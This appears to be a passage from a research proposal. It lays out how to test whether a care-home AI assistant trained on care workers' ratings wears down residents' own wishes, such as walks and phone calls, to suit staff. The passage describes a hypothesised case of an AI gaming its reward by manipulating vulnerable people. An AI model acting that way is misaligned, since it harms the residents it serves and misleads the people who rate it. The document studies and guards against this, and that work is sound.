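Researchers could test whether training on a third party's ratings makes an AI change people in ways they would reject. They would need to record the participants' wishes before the assistant arrives. An interviewer who doesn't work for the home could do this over several days, using picture cards or real choices where questions are too hard. The record should include wishes that take staff time, such as walks and telephone calls, and wishes that don't, such as which music to play. If the assistant is responding to staff convenience, the first kind should weaken more than the second.

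Researchers would then randomly assign participants to one of four versions of the same assistant. One would be trained on care workers' ratings, another on the participants' own ratings, and a third on a weighted combination. The fourth would get no further training, to show how people's wishes change without it through illness or life in a home. A fifth version could be given an instruction to put the resident first, like the one that helped some models in CareDistance.

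After several weeks, an interviewer who doesn't know which version of the assistant each person used would ask about the same wishes again. Another interview a few months later, after a period without the assistant, would show whether any changes lasted. Developers should not train on these interviews, because that would reward the assistant for influencing people's answers.

The researchers should count requests the assistant met separately from requests people stopped making. If Ruth asks for 20 walks in a month and gets 12, the home meets 60% of her requests. If she asks for four in a later month and gets them all, it meets 100%, although she goes out a third as often. Staff could also offer her a walk on fixed days, whether or not she asks, and record whether she accepts.

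| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Care workers' ratings rise while recorded wishes go unmet, mainly in the version trained on those ratings | Supports the claim |
| Wishes that cost staff time weaken more than the others, but only in that version | Supports it more strongly |
| Requests fall because the assistant arranges walks before people ask | Counts against it |
| Wishes weaken just as much with the untrained assistant | Points to illness, the home or the original model |
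| Wishes weaken equally whoever gives the ratings | Points to training on approval in general |
| Wishes change and people are glad of it at both later interviews | Leaves open whether the change was legitimate |

For the last result, researchers would have to check the conversations for signs of a legitimate change. They could also show participants what the assistant had said and ask whether they minded.

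Researchers could start with simulated residents whose wishes can change, then recruit healthy volunteers and use minor wishes, with an independent person able to stop the trial. It would be wrong to start with people like Ruth, because the test might make them lose the wishes it is meant to measure. Simulations would show whether the training method can produce the effect, but measuring how easily an assistant changes a real wish requires human participants.

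If a small trial found no difference, that would be weak evidence that there was none. If 10% of people normally gave up a recorded wish and the care workers' version raised this to 25%, researchers would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if they assigned versions by care home instead of by resident, because people in the same home share staff and routines.
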